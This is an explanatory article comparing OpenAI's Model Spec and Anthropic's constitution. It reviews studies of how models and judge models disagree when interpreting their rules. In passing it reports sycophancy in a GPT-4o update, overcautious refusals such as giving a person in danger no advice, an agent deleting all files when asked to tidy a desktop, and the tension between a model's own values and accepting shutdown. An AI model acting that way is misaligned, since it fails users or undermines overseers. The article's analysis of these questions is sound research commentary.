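He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022 for training a model on written principles:

1. A model answers a range of requests, including harmful ones.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of one principle, picked at random, and the first model revises the answer.
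3. The developers train a new model on the revised answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better follows a randomly chosen principle.
5. The developers use these choices to train the new model further.

In step 4, the judge has to decide what the principle means. If the principle is to minimise harm, the judge could count only physical injuries, or also include hurt feelings and damaged reputations. The new model learns from whichever reading the judge used. So models interpret the text both when they judge training examples and when they answer users.

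Anthropic also uses its constitution to create training data, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as written mainly for people, though the company trains and tests its models against it. OpenAI concedes that training can't cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

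### What OpenAI leaves open

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI (2025) set out the structure in an edition published a year earlier. Nobody can override its "root" rules, which mostly forbid things such as contributing to a catastrophe. OpenAI "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to its own system messages, to developers and to users. The lowest level consists of "guidelines", which a model may set aside when the context suggests that the user would want it to. For instance, the model can ignore the guideline against swearing if a user asks for a realistic pirate.

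People therefore settle many of the open questions, but rarely all. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions "as appropriate". It also wants the model to avoid actions it can't undo and keep its actions in proportion to the task, while still finishing quickly. OpenAI says lists like this help in grey areas "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule".

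Suppose the desktop holds 400 files, 30 of them old installers. One model might move everything into a folder, another might delete the installers and mention it afterwards, and a third might ask first. OpenAI's list could support any of these choices. OpenAI revised its guidance on side effects in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), but the guidance still relies on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

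The 2025 edition had a firm default for one kind of open question. If two root rules conflicted, the model was to do nothing. Doing nothing is usually cautious, but an agent that stops halfway through a job can cause damage.

OpenAI also admitted in that edition that it couldn't fully explain how a model should weigh its goals against each other. It included specific instructions partly as a template for handling conflicts between goals, because their relative importance is "otherwise hard to articulate in a document like this".

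### What Anthropic leaves open

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is the company's "final authority" on what it wants its model Claude to be. It absolutely prohibits a short list of actions, such as helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. For nearly everything else, Anthropic relies on Claude's judgement. This includes interpreting the document itself, where Claude is supposed to choose the reading that makes the whole text most coherent, taking account of the wording, Anthropic's explanations and the company's broader intentions.

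Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own, but also to accept correction or shutdown even when those values oppose it. It acknowledges that these aims may conflict and considers the question far from settled. Anthropic's default for now is that Claude may object but must not undermine legitimate human oversight. It expects to give Claude more freedom as trust grows, but sets no date or test for doing so. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* starts with the related open question of how and when Anthropic will amend the document.

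### Why the developers don't write more rules

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. Anthropic now thinks models have to understand the reasons behind a rule to act well in new situations, applying "broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". It accepts that fixed rules can make a model more predictable.

The constitution gives the example of a developer training a model always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional problems, even when that doesn't serve the user. The model could learn more broadly that protecting itself matters more than helping the person it is talking to. If training works this way, a badly chosen rule can affect behaviour far outside the cases it was written for.

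In March 2026, OpenAI defended explicit rules, arguing that intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide which requests to refuse, and the public would have no text to debate. A published rule also lets people tell whether surprising behaviour is a mistake or deliberate. OpenAI argued that "the cost of ambiguity increases" as models become more capable and more widely used, although it doubted that rules could cover everything that matters.

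Seven months later, OpenAI moved some way towards Anthropic's approach. It reorganised the Model Spec around five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. The values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The companies still differ over who should settle the questions their rules leave open. OpenAI leaves more of these to developers and users, and wrote in March that it didn't want models pursuing the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. Anthropic relies more on the values it tries to give Claude. Legal scholars would call its constitution a set of standards rather than rules, and Yuval Shany and a co-author think this choice has implications well beyond drafting style, according to University of Oxford's *Professor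 Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

### What happens when two principles conflict?

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps by forcing models to choose between good principles. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, three AI models wrote a request that made it hard to satisfy both values, along with two variants in which the user clearly favoured one side. More than 410,000 scenarios remained after the researchers removed failed attempts.

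In one scenario, following the user's instructions conflicted with giving good business advice. The user wanted a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing would "definitely" cut IT costs by 50%.

Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. For each value, Claude 4 Opus described possible answers on a scale from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly in favour), then matched each model's answer to a point on that scale. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. If six models score 6 and six score 3, for example, the disagreement is 1.5, because every score is 1.5 away from the mean of 4.5. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

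In a subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so this figure doesn't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. Disagreement between different companies' models also doesn't show that any one company's specification is faulty, because each company wants its own kind of model.

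The researchers therefore also tested the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the Spec and voted on whether each answer complied.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five complied | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
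| At least one failed | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

A "fail" includes answers that the judges considered ambiguous. The second row is unsurprising, because a varied set of answers is more likely to include a bad one. The third row is better evidence of a problem in the Spec, because if five models give very different answers and all of them fail, the Spec may not allow a good answer. All five OpenAI models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

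Some failures came from a direct conflict between rules. For example, a user might ask for information that is useful for research but risky. Answering may break the safety rules, and refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions". Under the 2025 default of doing nothing, the model would refuse, but only if both rules are root rules.

Even at the high end, at least one model gave an acceptable answer in about 90% of the scenarios, so most of the disagreements were not contradictions that made compliance impossible.

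### The judges disagreed too

The three judges read the same Spec and the same answers, but Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the answers and the other two in about 36%. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

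In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories made the curriculum inaccurate. Both are reasonable readings of a rule about being factual, so the rule may need to specify which one is meant.

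He and colleagues studied this kind of disagreement by asking five openly available models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules, in more than 85%. One of those two required an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". It's hard to say whether help with a spreadsheet formula does that, so some of the disagreement may be about whether a rule applies at all.

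### Can better wording make models agree?

He and his colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. First, they told the judges how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They tested 12 such instructions on the five most disputed rules. Judges who got no instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. But an instruction that helped with one rule didn't always help with another.

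The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. One judge model applied each rule in 12 different ways, to simulate 12 readers, while another model proposed new wording to reduce their disagreement. The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, which is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) when a share *p* of the readers think an answer complies. It is 0 when all 12 agree, about 0.41 when one dissents, and 1 when they split evenly.

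| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | Average entropy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
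| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72% to 95% on 5,000 conversations the researchers had set aside for testing. To see why, suppose a student asks when Brazil abolished slavery, and a model answers "1888". Under the first rule in the table, a literal reader might fail this answer because it doesn't oppose slavery, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would probably pass it. Under the revised rule, both would pass it because giving a date doesn't promote slavery.

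But the revised rule also requires less. A model that changes the subject when a user praises torture has arguably broken the old rule but not the new one. Three of the five revisions replaced a duty to do something with a ban, and ordinary answers rarely break such bans. He and colleagues accept that rewriting can shift a rule's meaning and that the result may not match what the rule's writers wanted, though most of their seven human reviewers saw no substantial shift in the revisions they selected.

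### Is the disagreement a defect?

Zhang and colleagues mostly treat disagreement as a sign that the text needs work, but a developer could reply that some of it is intended. In one scenario, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges passed every answer. OpenAI could call this room for judgement, but it's hard to see who benefits when a model gives a person in danger no advice.

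Differences in people's circumstances cannot explain these results either, because every model received the same request. Differences between companies are easier to defend, since users can choose the model they prefer. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. But when one OpenAI model helps with a request and another refuses it, whether a user gets help depends on which model happens to answer.

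Some of this is due to the models rather than the text. The five OpenAI models differed in size and ability, and a model can break a clear rule. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec prohibited this. These particular gaps may also have closed since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record several later revisions of the Spec and a plan to remove all five models from ChatGPT by the end of August 2026. Neither experiment tested Anthropic's 2026 constitution, so they don't show whether its long explanations make models agree more than a list of principles did.

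OpenAI now runs its own tests of how well models follow the Spec, using a set of scenarios that Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. OpenAI believes that the results show broad improvement over time, and that a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. Such a test works best where OpenAI has already decided the right answer, so it probably reveals less about the questions OpenAI has left open.

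He and colleagues accept that vague wording can be a legitimate choice, but point out that AI training has no equivalent of the court rulings that limit the harm vague wording does in law. When a model settles an unclear point in one conversation, nothing ensures that another model will later settle it the same way.

The nearest substitute is for the developer to find the disputed cases and add them to the specification. OpenAI lists ambiguities that lead to different behaviour among its reasons for updating the Spec, and wrote in March that the Spec's examples usually involve hard, borderline requests. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in October have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Requests on which OpenAI's own models disagree would make better examples. Where OpenAI would accept either answer, it could say so, much as the IETF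 does with the keyword MAY.
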